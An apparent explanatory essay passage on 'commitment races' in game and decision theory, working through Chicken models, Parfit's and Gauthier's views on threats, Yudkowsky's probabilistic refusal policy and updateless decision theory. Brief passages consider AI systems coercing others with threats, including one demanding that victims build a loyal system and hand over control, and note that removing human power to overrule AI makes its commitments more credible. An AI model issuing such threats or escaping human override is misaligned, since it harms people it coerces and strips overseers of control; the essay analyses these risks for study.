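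He compares the agents' position to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot or pass and let it grow. Both do well if they keep passing, but each would like to take the larger share just before the other does. Similarly, agents would all benefit from learning more about the world and each other before they commit, but each benefits from committing sooner, when it knows less.

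### To commit or to think

The Chicken payoffs can illustrate the argument, although Kokotajlo doesn't give this model. Suppose each of two agents either commits now to going straight or keeps thinking. If both keep thinking, they have time to find an agreement that both will keep, so they both swerve and get 3 each. If only one commits, the other learns of the commitment and swerves, so the committed agent gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both commit, they crash.

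| | Other agent thinks | Other agent commits now |
|---|---|---|
| You think | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| You commit now | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs are again those of Chicken, but the agent now chooses when to commit. If p is the chance that the other agent commits now, the same calculation as before shows that committing now is better only if p is below one half.

In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent therefore commits half the time. A quarter of their meetings end in a crash, and they average 2 each, whereas they would each get 3 if both kept thinking. There are also two asymmetric equilibria, in which one agent always commits and the other always thinks. Nobody crashes in those, but the agents need some way to know which of them should commit.

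So committing early isn't always best, even for a best-responder. Compared with thinking, committing gains you 1 if the other agent is thinking and loses you 1 if it has committed too. The limit was three quarters when the choice was between locking your wheel and looking, because looking could get you at most 1. Here a thinker can get 3 if it meets another thinker, so committing has to do better to be worthwhile.

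*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) describes two updateless agents in much the same position. Each avoids using any knowledge of the other's demands that would weaken its own bargaining position, so in effect they choose simultaneously in a game of Chicken. The more each agent expects the other to swerve, the more reason it has to go straight, and nothing guarantees that their expectations will match.

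In this model, agents commit early less often when a crash is worse. If crashing gave each agent −9 instead of 0, each would commit one time in eleven. They would crash in one meeting out of 121, and each would get about 2.8 on average.

But this assumes that a committed agent always asks for the same thing. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) lets the agent choose how much to demand. In its model, two countries share a territory, and each can irrevocably claim a larger part of it. They fight if both make claims, or if one makes a claim and the other won't concede. Making war more destructive can then make it more likely, because each country expects the other to concede more to avoid it, and so has more to gain from a claim. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that this may explain the many provocations and proxy wars of the Cold War.

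China and India are a historical example of two sides that both committed. In 1958 and 1959, they began moving troops into remote, mostly unoccupied parts of their disputed border. Neither wanted a war, but neither could back down once its troops were there, and they fought one in 1962.

### Expecting others to yield

An agent can also commit because it wrongly believes that others will see what it does. *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (Gibbard 1992) considers a driver in Chicken who reasons as though she moves first, when both drivers choose at once. She works out that the other driver's best response to her going straight would be to swerve, so she goes straight. If he reasons the same way, they crash.

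Gibbard says the mistake comes from confusing two statements. If both drivers are rational and know what rationality requires, she can accept that "if I am going to go straight, he expects me to". It doesn't follow that "if I were to go straight, he would expect me to". He compares her to someone who has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect the money by marking the correct total on a multiple-choice test. She is good at arithmetic, so if she is going to conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130. But she would be foolish to mark $130 in order to get more than $125.

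Her reasoning would be sound if the other driver could predict whatever she did, as the machine in the demand game could. So an agent that wants to win a commitment race needs evidence that others will learn of its commitment in time to adapt.

The agent also needs evidence that others would give way, and people often don't expect that of each other. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), 288 students in Jena played the ultimatum game in pairs for €12. If the responder rejected the offer, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit, in front of the proposer, to reject any offer below an amount she chose. If both cared only about money, she would insist on €10 and the proposer would settle for €2.

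No responder did this. Over 16 rounds, each with a new partner, responders insisted on an average of about €6.45. In another version, both students could commit at the same time, so they risked making incompatible demands. Most asked for half, and in the later rounds nearly every pair reached an agreement. Pairs failed to agree more often in the version without commitments, where proposers asked for more.

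These students could make perfectly binding commitments and still didn't race to make greedy ones. This is evidence against assuming people will commit as aggressively as best-responders would, but weaker evidence about agents with other values or stakes much larger than €12. DiGiovanni likewise doesn't expect extreme demands to be the norm, because more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. But he doubts we can be confident of this for AI systems whose values differ from ours, since some may think the chance to exploit others is worth the risk of a fight.

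### The value of keeping options open

In the comments on *The Commitment Races problem*, a reader objected that commitments remove future options, which anyone who can't predict the future well has good reason to keep. People are reluctant to swear oaths even though they can usually break them if they must, so an agent that really could bind itself should be far more hesitant.

Kokotajlo replied that he had allowed for this. An agent that commits too soon may do something foolish out of ignorance, but if it waits too long, it may lack a commitment when it needs one. Each agent has to balance these risks, but the best time to commit for its own purposes is earlier than the time that would be best for everybody.

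Both could be right, depending on how much flexibility is worth. Suppose that committing now lowers your payoff by k, whatever the other agent does, because you give up options you might need. Then committing is better only if p is below (1 − k)/2.

| Value of the lost options (k) | How often each agent commits now | Meetings that end in a crash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 2 |
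| 0.5 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 16 | 2.5 |
| 1 or more | Never | None | 3 |

If the options an agent loses by committing are worth at least 1, the most it could gain by committing against a thinker, then the reader is right and there is no race. If they are worth less, there is still a race, but a milder one. The agents do better on average when committing means losing more, because the larger loss deters them both.

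This also explains how the ability to commit can benefit each agent individually but leave them all worse off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that this ability, used carefully, generally benefits the agent that has it. That is true when the agent's rivals can't commit. But in this model, the two agents average 2 when both can commit and 3 when neither can.

The reader also argued that a commitment race is a race for knowledge, which the more powerful agent will usually win because it can better predict the consequences of its commitments. Kokotajlo agreed that knowledge is part of the race, but denied that more knowledge always brings more power. A coward that knows enough to foresee an ignorant rival's commitment will give way to it, as in Dai's case of the "stupid winners".

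### Would a clever agent be so foolish?

Kokotajlo considers the objection that an intelligent agent would never make a commitment that even an ordinary person can see might end in disaster. He replies that the agent may not yet be intelligent when it commits. The race rewards it for committing while it still knows little, so it may be much less wise when it commits than when it faces the consequences. As a toddler, one of his friends used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. It would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to that. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless for the rest of his life, and says he is now glad he couldn't bind himself to it.

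DiGiovanni adds that even a wise agent may take a gamble that turns out badly. Agents have to choose their demands while they are uncertain about each other. If they end up fighting, the fight always looks like a mistake afterwards, because some agreement they could have made would have left both better off. In the symmetric equilibrium of the commit-or-think model, for instance, the agents crash a quarter of the time even though neither makes an error. Two agents that each meant only to resist unfair demands could end up at war because they disagreed about what was fair.

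Another objection in *The Commitment Races problem* is that an AI system which falls for this argument would fall for any argument that it must act before it's too late, and so would be too gullible to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo says he hopes so, but wouldn't count on it. His caution seems right, because the argument for committing early is sometimes sound. If you have good evidence that the other agent is still thinking and will give way, committing gets you 4 and thinking gets you 3. A careful agent with that evidence might therefore commit early, not just a gullible one.

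*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence, argues that an agent has no real need to hurry. According to the post, the agent only has to commit before it simulates the other side and sees what that side has committed to, and before its own reasoning becomes too long for the other side to simulate. Until then, it can think for as long as it likes about what to commit to.

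That would remove most of the pressure if an agent could think about bargaining without thinking about whom it might bargain with. The post's author soon became less sure that this was possible, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough to learn what it would threaten. This is the same danger that made Kokotajlo's agents hurry to commit. The author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but three days later reported a potentially fatal flaw involving commitments with exceptions.

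### Commitments with exceptions

If the problem with committing early is that you might be missing something, you could make a commitment that allows for what you might learn, as a reader suggested to Kokotajlo. For example, you could commit to a plan "unless I find an agent with commitment X" before you know whether such an agent exists. You would avoid acting on ignorance, and others would have a reason to tell you what you had missed.

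Conditional commitments can solve some problems. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes earlier work in economics on commitments that depend on other players' commitments. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player can commit to cooperating if the other does too, and neither then gains by backing out. But the players have to reveal their commitments, or the source code of their models, which may be impractical.

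If the commit-or-think model also allows conditional commitments, an agent can bind itself now to swerve if the other agent will swerve, and to go straight otherwise. An agent with this rule gets 3 against a thinker or another agent with the rule, and crashes against an agent that has committed to going straight. An agent that commits to going straight gets 4 against a thinker and 0 against an agent with the rule. If more than a quarter of agents have the rule and the rest are thinkers, going straight averages less than 3, so nobody gains by committing to it.

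Reaching that quarter is difficult. An agent that follows the rule never earns more than it would by thinking, and it earns 1 less whenever it meets an agent committed to going straight. A best-responder that expects to meet even a few such agents will therefore prefer to think, although everybody would benefit if enough agents adopted the rule.

Kokotajlo replied to the reader that a conditional commitment is still a commitment, and you have to decide which conditions to include. Thinking of all the right exceptions could take a very long time. Meanwhile, you might realise that a certain kind of agent will threaten you whatever you commit to. If you are a best-responder, you will then make an exception for that agent, and so give in to it.

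The 2025 forum post raises concerns about a flaw of this kind. Suppose you resolve never to yield to an agent that has bound itself to an ultimatum, except when it did so before it could have known that you would make this exception. If everyone makes the same exception, an agent that binds itself in complete ignorance does very well, so the race may start again. The exception seems harmless because it saves you from a fight with such agents and can't encourage any of them, since it excludes those that were counting on it.

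DiGiovanni distinguishes two reasons why an early commitment might go wrong. An agent may have overlooked something, such as another reasonable way to divide the gains, and adding conditions to the commitment can fix that. An agent may also avoid letting its demand depend on the other side's demand because it would then get less. Being able to add conditions doesn't remove that incentive, and two agents that both follow it can still make incompatible demands.

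### What would weaken the pressure

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, partly because of reputation. As Kokotajlo says, even a best-responder won't hand over its lunch money if it expects this to attract more bullies. With the Chicken payoffs, you lose 1 by refusing to swerve for a committed driver. If your refusal persuades even one later driver to think instead of committing, you get 3 from that meeting instead of 1, which more than makes up for the loss.

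He suspects that reputation would protect AI systems less. A threat might be so devastating that resisting it for the sake of later encounters isn't worth the damage, and a very powerful system may not expect to meet many others that could bully it. He adds that an agent may gain from committing first even in a repeated game. Many different outcomes can be stable in such a game if the players punish anyone who departs from them, so the first agent to commit to punishing departures from its favourite outcome may get that outcome.

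Reputation can also strengthen a commitment. Schelling points out that a union that bargains with many employers can stake its reputation on a demand, because conceding to one employer would weaken its position with the others. An employer that deals with only one union can't do the same. The tactic works only if outsiders can see both the demand and the result, so two parties that fear a stalemate may agree to negotiate in secret.

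A small chance that commitments will fail may make the race to commit more intense. *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) studies bargainers who can try to bind themselves at a small cost. As Baliga and Sjöström summarise the result, a small chance of failure leads both sides to try to claim everything.

Suppose two people are dividing 100 points, each attempt to commit works 90% of the time, and they split the points evenly if neither is bound. The other person tries to claim all 100. If you don't try to commit, you get 50 when her attempt fails and nothing otherwise, an average of 5. If you try to claim everything too, you average 9.5, because when her attempt fails, yours will usually succeed and get you all 100. Trying is also better if she doesn't try, as long as it takes little effort. So you both try, and 81% of the time you both succeed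 and get nothing. If attempts never failed, trying against someone who was sure to claim everything would gain you nothing, so it wouldn't be worth the effort.

In Chicken, a driver who gives way still gets a payoff of 1, so the drivers are more cautious. Even there, making commitments unreliable doesn't reduce crashes until they fail more than half the time. Below that rate, each driver tries to commit more often, and a quarter of meetings still end in a crash.

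It helps more if an agent can choose to back down by accepting a penalty that both sides know. Chlaß and Miettinen report that in theory bargainers then reach agreement, and commitment typically affects only how they divide the gains. In *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, Dutta shows that bargainers also reach agreement if they are uncertain about the penalty when they make their demands, as long as it turns out to be the same for both and they learn it before deciding whether to back down.

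When a person can overrule an AI system, the system has a way to back down from its commitments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that this makes those commitments less credible, so people who want to bargain hard have a reason to give up that control. It also warns that commitments by a few agents could trigger further commitments across a network and do far more damage than anyone intended.

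Finally, an agent has less reason to commit if it doubts that others will notice. Suppose nobody else commits early, and a thinker notices your commitment with probability s. If she notices, she gives way. If she doesn't, you can't reach an agreement with her, and she goes straight half the time. By committing, you average 4s + 2(1 − s) = 2 + 2s, which is more than the 3 you would get by thinking only if s is above one half. Most people's private resolutions go unnoticed, but others may well notice an AI system's commitment if they can read its code. This is partly why Kokotajlo expects AI systems to make credible commitments more easily than people do.

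## Can an agent be too smart to threaten?

A commitment race can occur only if agents give in to the commitments they discover, and Yudkowsky denies that a sufficiently clever agent would. If everyone knows that an agent won't reward threats, nobody gains by threatening it, so it loses nothing by knowing what others have committed to. That would support his 2009 principle that knowledge should never harm a rational agent.

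An agent might also be too smart to threaten others credibly, because they would expect it to reconsider before carrying out a threat if doing so would hurt it too. This matters less here than the separate question of whether being smart can protect a potential victim.

### The slave and the coconut

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguishes threats from warnings. Suppose someone says she will do something unless you comply. This is a warning if doing it would be worse for you but not for her, and a threat if it would be worse for both of you.

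Parfit imagines a world where nobody can lie convincingly, perhaps because lie detectors have become cheap and accurate, and where nobody does what she believes will be worse for herself. In that world, you would gain by becoming a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out her threats, even when doing so is worse for her. People could see that you had changed, so they would believe your threats and give in. You could demand the largest share of every joint project, or even enslave people by threatening to destroy them along with yourself.

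Parfit's answer is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who never gives in to threats, even when refusing is worse for him. If a threat-fulfiller threatened such a person, she would have to carry out the threat at a loss. She can foresee this, so she leaves him alone.

In a case called My Slavery, two people share a desert island. One is a threat-fulfiller with a bomb that will blow up the island unless she regularly dials a secret number, so killing her would achieve nothing. She threatens to set it off unless the other person works for her. He then makes himself a threat-ignorer, which she can plainly see, and his slavery ends. Parfit thinks this change was rational, since the man gained a great deal and took only a small risk.

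One day she forgets that he has changed, and threatens to blow them both up unless he hands over a coconut. He refuses, and she carries out the threat. Parfit argues that the refusal was irrational, because it was disastrous for him and better for no one. It can be rational to acquire a disposition even though acting on it is irrational, which Parfit calls "rational irrationality".

So Parfit's threat-ignorer isn't protected by being clever. A drug could protect him too, as it does in another of Parfit's cases. A robber threatens a man's children to make him open his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. He begs the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only leave.

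Parfit remarks that the woman with the bomb had foolishly not threatened to ignore such a change in her slave. If she had, she would have kept making her demands after he changed, and he couldn't have freed himself safely. He was therefore in another commitment race, because he had to change before she thought of making this threat.

Parfit points out that a threat-ignorer, even when he succeeds, does no better than he would have in a world without threats. A threat-fulfiller can do better, as long as few others ignore her threats. Each person might therefore gain by becoming both, whatever the others did. But if everyone did so, nobody could profit from threats, and everyone would risk an accident like the one with the coconut.

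### Is it irrational to refuse?

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, rejects the idea that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. The paper's main example is a farmer whose crops ripen a week before his neighbour's. She will help him with his harvest if he sincerely assures her that he will help with hers. But he is about to retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning the favour once she has helped him. If he judges each act only by its consequences, he already knows that he won't help her, so he can't sincerely assure her that he will, and he has to harvest alone.

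Parfit thinks it might be rational for the farmer to make himself believe, falsely, that he ought to return the favour. Gauthier thinks he really ought to return it. On Gauthier's account, a way of making decisions is rational if using it makes your life go as well as possible, including through the opportunities it opens up, such as getting help with your harvest because you keep your word.

Someone could defend the threat-ignorer in the same way, since he escapes threats by being the kind of person who refuses. But Gauthier says you should keep a commitment only if you expect to end up better off than if you had never made it, a condition meant partly to free people from foolish promises. The farmer passes this test, but the man on the island probably fails it, because his life as a slave was still worth living and probably better than a short period of freedom followed by death. Gauthier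 doesn't discuss the coconut, but his test seems to support Parfit's view of it.

Gauthier and Parfit would disagree about smaller threats. Suppose people who know you ignore threats offer you $5 instead of $4. After ten such meetings you are $10 ahead. Then someone threatens to leave you with nothing unless you accept $4, and you refuse. You are still $6 better off than if you had never adopted the policy, so Gauthier can call the refusal rational even if nobody else hears about it. Parfit would say you threw away $4.

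Gauthier's test also explains why an agent that reconsiders may be unable to make believable threats. Suppose two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane, and one threatens to let it decay if the other stops contributing. If she stops anyway, he would rather maintain the lane alone than carry out the threat, and carrying it out would leave him worse off than if he had never made it. Since he knows this, he can't make the threat sincerely. He might avoid the problem by adopting a general policy, as a firm does when it retaliates against every price cut because this is profitable overall. But no such policy could rationally include a threat to bring disaster on himself, since the policy's benefits could not make up for carrying out that threat. An agent that reconsiders may therefore be unable to deter bullies as well as unable to bully others. Gauthier had earlier defended nuclear deterrence,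 and concedes here that rational deterrence is more limited than he had thought.

### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky's proposal is much less drastic than Parfit's, because the agent usually gives in. In a comment on *The Commitment Races problem*, he considers a case where he and someone else must split $10, and he thinks $5 each is fair. If she demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. She averages slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so she would have done better to ask for $5.

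If she demands $9, the same reasoning gives a probability slightly below 5/9, since 9 × 5/9 is also 5. In general, you accept a demand for d dollars with a probability just under 5/d. The averages below are rounded.

| She demands | You accept with probability just under | She averages | You average | You would get by always accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 5/6 | $5 | $3.33 | $4 |
| $7 | 5/7 | $5 | $2.14 | $3 |
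| $8 | 5/8 | $5 | $1.25 | $2 |
| $9 | 5/9 | $5 | $0.56 | $1 |

The last two columns show what the policy costs you if she doesn't respond to it. If she demands $6 whatever happens, you get $4 five times in six and nothing otherwise, for an average of about $3.33. You would have got $4 by always accepting, so you lose about 67 cents on average. A strict threat-ignorer would get nothing from her.

Yudkowsky adds that she can't escape the policy by committing before he does, because the chance that he accepts depends only on how much she demands. A best-responder, by contrast, gives way once the other driver has locked her steering wheel.

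The policy would also remove the incentive to commit early in Chicken. Suppose that two agents who both keep thinking will agree to swerve and get 3 each, which they regard as fair. If one instead commits to going straight, the other can swerve with a probability just under three quarters. The committed agent then averages just under 4 × ¾ = 3, so it gains nothing by committing early. The agent that kept thinking averages about 0.75, compared with 1 if it always swerved.

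Parfit's objection still applies on a smaller scale. When your random number means you must refuse, you could still get $4 by accepting. Unless others expect you to refuse anyway, the policy won't deter anyone, so you need a way to bind yourself to it or a theory on which following it is rational.

### Who decides what is fair?

An earlier version of the idea appears in Yudkowsky's (2013) forum post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Two players who can read each other's source code play a prisoner's dilemma four times. In each round they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Over the four rounds, they get 12 each if both always cooperate and 8 each if both always defect.

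Now one player offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth, if the other cooperates in all four. This would give the first player 14 and the second 9. A best-responder would accept, because 9 is more than 8. Yudkowsky would refuse, because otherwise anyone who could read his code would offer him only this deal.

But the other player may sincerely have a different idea of fairness. Suppose she thinks 13 for her and 11 for him is fair, and he thinks they should get 12 each. If he accepts her version, he rewards people for holding convenient beliefs about fairness. If he refuses to deal, they get 8 each. Yudkowsky suggests that he accept something like 11 for her and 10 for him. She gets less than the 12 she would have got under his idea of fairness, so she gains nothing by holding out for hers, and both still do better than 8.

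A reader proposed a less wasteful arrangement, in which each player gets what the other thinks he or she deserves. She would get 12 and he would get 11. Another reader pointed out that her idea of fairness would then affect only his payoff. She would lose nothing by deciding that he deserved less, and an agent with even a trace of spite would do so. Some waste seems necessary to deter such claims.

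Yudkowsky's rule starts from a fair outcome, which he calls "magical" because he doesn't say how to find it. Finding one is easy enough when splitting $10, but there is no natural unit for comparing how much two agents value an outcome. If one of them did more of the work and the other needs the money more, several divisions may look fair. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), a later attempt to formalise and generalise the idea, also gives each player a set of fair outcomes at the start.

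Without some idea of fairness, it's hard to say who is threatening whom. Yudkowsky's policy of sometimes rejecting $6 demands is a threat in the usual sense, since a rejection hurts both sides and the policy is meant to make the other side ask for less. Parfit likewise allows that a threat-ignorer could be a threat-fulfiller who has threatened to ignore other people's threats. Someone who insists on $5 leaves $5 for the other side, but this counts in her favour only if you already think an even split is right.

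You also have to tell threats from warnings. Suppose a house buyer says he won't pay more than $16,000 because he can get an equally good house next door for that price. Holding out for more gains the seller nothing, since the buyer will take the other house. Schelling's buyer, who stood to lose a $5,000 bet if he paid more than $16,000, is also giving a warning by Parfit's definition, because the bet makes him better off walking away. To resist him, the seller has to ask why he made the bet and whether he would have made it if he had expected the seller to ignore it, but a best-responder never asks these questions. Some warnings involve no trick. Parfit notes that the strong can exploit the weak without making any threats if the strong lose nothing by hurting them.

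### Will AI systems be this sensible?

Kokotajlo mostly agreed with Yudkowsky's comment. Kokotajlo's own argument was about best-responders, and an agent that sometimes turns down $4 to discourage greedy demands isn't one. He thinks any agent that deserves to be called rational will probably handle these situations safely, but he isn't confident that people will build AI systems like that.

Experts asked to explain rationality today would offer one of the standard decision theories or the advice to best-respond to one's opponents. An AI system might also pick up such habits from its surroundings while it was still fairly stupid, and they would serve it well whenever it acted alone. By the time it could redesign itself, it might already be in a commitment race.

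He also gave reasons for optimism. An agent that understands the danger of being a best-responder will want to stop being one, and few agents are best-responders to begin with. Evolution and culture have given people defences against bullies. If enough potential victims have such defences, bullying mostly leads to damaging fights, and the victims may gang up on the bully.

Wei Dai doubted that humans are good at resisting threats. Many people give in to threats of hell, which he regards as bluffs, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. AI systems that learn from people or defer to them might be no better. Kokotajlo answered that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, but kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it.

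This is a fair point about societies, but it doesn't show that the people in them are too smart to threaten. They are safe because somebody else punishes kidnappers. Dai also feared that future exploitation could be far worse than today's. Exploiters now have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content if they want them to work, but an AI system could demand that its victims build another system loyal to it and hand over control.

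### The same argument in reverse

Martín Soto raised a more basic objection in the same discussion. Yudkowsky's policy punishes demands above $5 to make other people adapt to his idea of fairness. But the other player could punish him for having that idea, to make him adapt to hers.

Suppose she thinks she should get $6, and refuses to deal with anyone whose policy is to resist this. You get nothing from her if you keep your policy and $4 if you drop it, so you have the same reason to adapt to her as she had to adapt to you. Which of you should hold out depends on what you each believed about the other beforehand. If you both hold out, you both get nothing.

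Yudkowsky replied that superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than people, wouldn't treat bargaining as a contest in which the more sophisticated player gets $9. He expects them to bargain in a way that gives neither side a reason to try to outwit the other. If he met someone who did treat it as a contest, he would refuse anything less than $9 for himself, however sophisticated they were.

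Soto accepted that a superintelligence could do this, but asked why most of them would. The rule that nobody should profit from being more sophisticated is itself a more abstract notion of fairness. A new superintelligence might want to be stubborn because it believed that most others were simulating it and would adapt to whatever it did. Yudkowsky had dismissed the failed bargain as the opponent's misfortune, but Soto pointed out that the refuser loses money too.

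Yudkowsky returned to the question in the comments on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). He wrote that a rational agent should never have to avoid information unless some perverse agent punishes it for learning, and that the punisher should lose by doing this. Soto replied that he had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligences would arrive at compatible notions of fairness.

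Soto also questioned the assumption that greater intelligence must make agreement easier. A cleverer Go program will beat a human more easily, but not a copy of itself. Similarly, cleverer bargainers can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a bit more than their share. The comparison is imperfect because one player has to lose at Go, whereas both bargainers gain if they agree. Soto allows that the ability to cooperate may grow faster than the ability to cheat, but that needs a separate argument, because it doesn't follow from the agents' being very clever.

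### Opponents who have already committed

Kokotajlo suggested building AI systems with a nearly absolute rule against letting anyone exploit them. Anthony DiGiovanni doubted that this would be reliable, because it works only if potential exploiters adapt to the rule. They might have committed to a large demand for the same reason the AI systems committed to resisting one, which is that compromising would have weakened their position.

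In reply, Kokotajlo distinguished being exploited from being hurt. Nobody can exploit a rock, or an agent that never gives in, because exploitation means the exploiter gains. But somebody could still do terrible things to such an agent. DiGiovanni agreed, and said it was therefore trivially true that refusing to give in prevents exploitation, but the hard part is avoiding the terrible things.

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that would act like idiots when they meet someone who seems committed. DiGiovanni objected that a ruinous threat may instead result from a sensible gamble that went wrong.

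Yudkowsky's $10 game shows how easily such a gamble can be profitable. Suppose one person in ten accepts any demand, the rest follow his policy of accepting a $9 demand about 56% of the time, and the person making the demand can't tell them apart. By demanding $9, she averages 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 5 = $5.40, which is more than the $5 she would get by being fair. To deter her, the others would have to accept at most about 51% of the time. If more than five people in nine accepted everything, demanding $9 would still earn her more than being fair, even if everyone else refused. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that the penalty for unfair demands has to be steep enough to allow for a few people who accept them. An agent whose policy others can see doesn't have this problem, because they can tell who will pay and make greedy demands only of those people.

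DiGiovanni still expects ruinous commitments to be rare, because an agent would probably take such a risk only if it had little to lose and values that are extreme by human standards. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, he also expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but he objects to how confidently people argue that they must.

### A policy without a theory

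Dai wasn't sure a good solution exists, even in principle. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, and thought everyone else who tried had got stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one particular game, but Dai couldn't see how to turn this into even an informal decision theory.

The policy is harder to apply outside the $10 game, where you know how much there is to divide, what is fair, what the other player is demanding and what will happen if you refuse. In most negotiations you would have to work all of these out, and a mistake about any of them could make you refuse a reasonable offer or accept an unreasonable one. Dai thought it just as plausible that agents will simply try to win commitment races by being as clever as they can, perhaps with some trade and cooperation.

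Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to solve. He said he had been describing properties a solution should have, to rule out proposals he considered naive. He had invented timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents would have to defect against each other in a prisoner's dilemma. He recommended being just as suspicious of the idea that whoever moves logically first gets $9 and the other gets $1.

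His suspicion about the prisoner's dilemma was reasonable, since programs that can read each other's code can cooperate. But in that game the players only have to find a way to reach an outcome that is obviously good for both. In bargaining they also have to choose between outcomes that favour one player or the other, and Yudkowsky's policy assumes they have already made that choice.

### How many opponents have to respond?

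We can calculate when the policy is worth having. Suppose that everyone you meet would demand d dollars out of 10 if you always accepted, and that a fraction r of them know your policy and will ask for $5 instead. The rest demand d anyway, either because they have already committed or because they don't know about your policy. You average

5r + (1 − r)(10 − d) × 5/d

with the policy and 10 − d without it. The policy is better when r is more than (10 − d)/10. If the usual demand is $6, more than 40% of the people you meet have to respond. If it is $9, more than 10% is enough, because you have so little to lose by refusing. Someone who refused every unfair demand outright would need twice as many people to respond in each case.

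These modest requirements make the policy look attractive for ordinary haggling. But they depend on a failed deal leaving you with nothing, which is only slightly worse than accepting $1.

Suppose instead that an arsonist demands $100 and threatens to burn down your house, which is worth $100,000 to you. Carrying out the threat would cost her $100 in effort and risk. To keep her from profiting on average, you can pay at most half the time, since ½ × 100 − ½ × 100 = 0. If she threatens you anyway and follows through when you refuse, you lose $50,050 on average, compared with $100 if you always pay. Even if every potential arsonist would threaten someone who always pays, paying half the time is better for you only if fewer than about one in 500 would threaten you anyway.

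A reputation for refusing to give in protects you at little risk when the worst that can happen is a lost bargain. But if a single stubborn opponent can ruin you, you would need to be almost certain that nobody will test that reputation, whether by accident, on principle or because she committed before she had heard of you.

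## Can an agent learn something and still act as if it had not?

A policy of refusing threats works only if the agent will refuse even after learning that refusing will hurt it. A best-responder won't do that, and Parfit thought that nobody rational would. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai set out in a 2009 LessWrong post called *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes an agent that would. The agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything, whatever it learns later.

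### Choosing a policy first

An updateless choice goes like this:

1. List everything you might learn before you have to act.
2. List your possible policies. A policy names an action for each thing you might learn.
3. Work out how well each policy would do on average, using the probabilities you held before learning anything. Include how other people would react to your having that policy.
4. Choose the best policy. When you learn something, do what the policy prescribes for it.

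The standard example is a bet called counterfactual mugging. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto's 2024 post, describes a version in which someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000 only if he predicts that you would have paid after heads. The coin lands heads. Paying now gains you nothing, so a best-responder keeps the money. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth ½ × 1,000 − ½ × 100 = $450 on average, compared with nothing for a policy of not paying. An updateless agent therefore pays, even though it knows the coin landed heads.

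The agent still uses what it learns. In Dai's example, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn that starts with five red and five white. Before each draw, the agent states the chance of red and gets a score for accuracy. The policy with the best average score is to state the share of red among the remaining balls, which is one half at first and four ninths if the first ball is red. Ordinary updating gives the same answers. The two methods give different answers only when what the agent would do in one situation affects what happens to it in another, usually because somebody predicts its behavior.

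Chicken is such a case. You might learn whether the other driver has locked her wheel. Suppose she can foresee your policy and locks her wheel only if doing so benefits her. If your policy is to swerve when you see a locked wheel, she locks it and you get 1. If your policy is to go straight even then, she has no reason to lock it, so you both swerve and get 3. The second policy is better, and under it you can watch her wheel openly without being worse off.

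This is why the theory seems to remove the harm of knowing. In the comments on Soto's post, Yudkowsky describes updateless learning as reacting to news the way your past self would have wanted. An agent that does this doesn't need to stay ignorant of anything.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests the name "commitment theory" for ideas of this kind, because they address a different question from the standard decision theories. The name fits, since an updateless agent has in effect committed itself to a policy. The difficulty is that it can commit itself to a bad policy.

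### How many opponents will back down?

The argument for going straight assumed that the other driver would adapt to your policy. Suppose instead that only a share r of your opponents are responsive, meaning that they commit only against agents who yield. The rest are stubborn and have committed regardless of your policy, perhaps because they committed before hearing of you.

| Your policy towards committed opponents | Responsive opponent | Stubborn opponent | Average |
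|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refuse to yield | 3 | 0 | 3r |

Refusing is better only if r is above one third. You can lower this threshold by refusing only some of the time. If you yield with a probability just under three quarters, as you would under Yudkowsky's refusal policy, responsive opponents still gain nothing by committing, and you get about 0.75 from the stubborn ones. This is better than always yielding if r is above one ninth. Either way, the right policy depends on r, which you have to estimate before you meet anyone.

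If you always refuse to swerve and then see a locked wheel, you know that the driver is stubborn, since a responsive one would have left it unlocked. You drive on, knowing that you will crash. An updateless agent accepts this because the same policy earns it 3 whenever it meets a responsive driver. If responsive drivers are rare, the agent is in the position of Parfit's man with the coconut and gains little from its policy.

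An agent that takes r to be 1 without evidence makes the same mistake as Gibbard's driver, who goes straight, assuming the other driver will have foreseen it.

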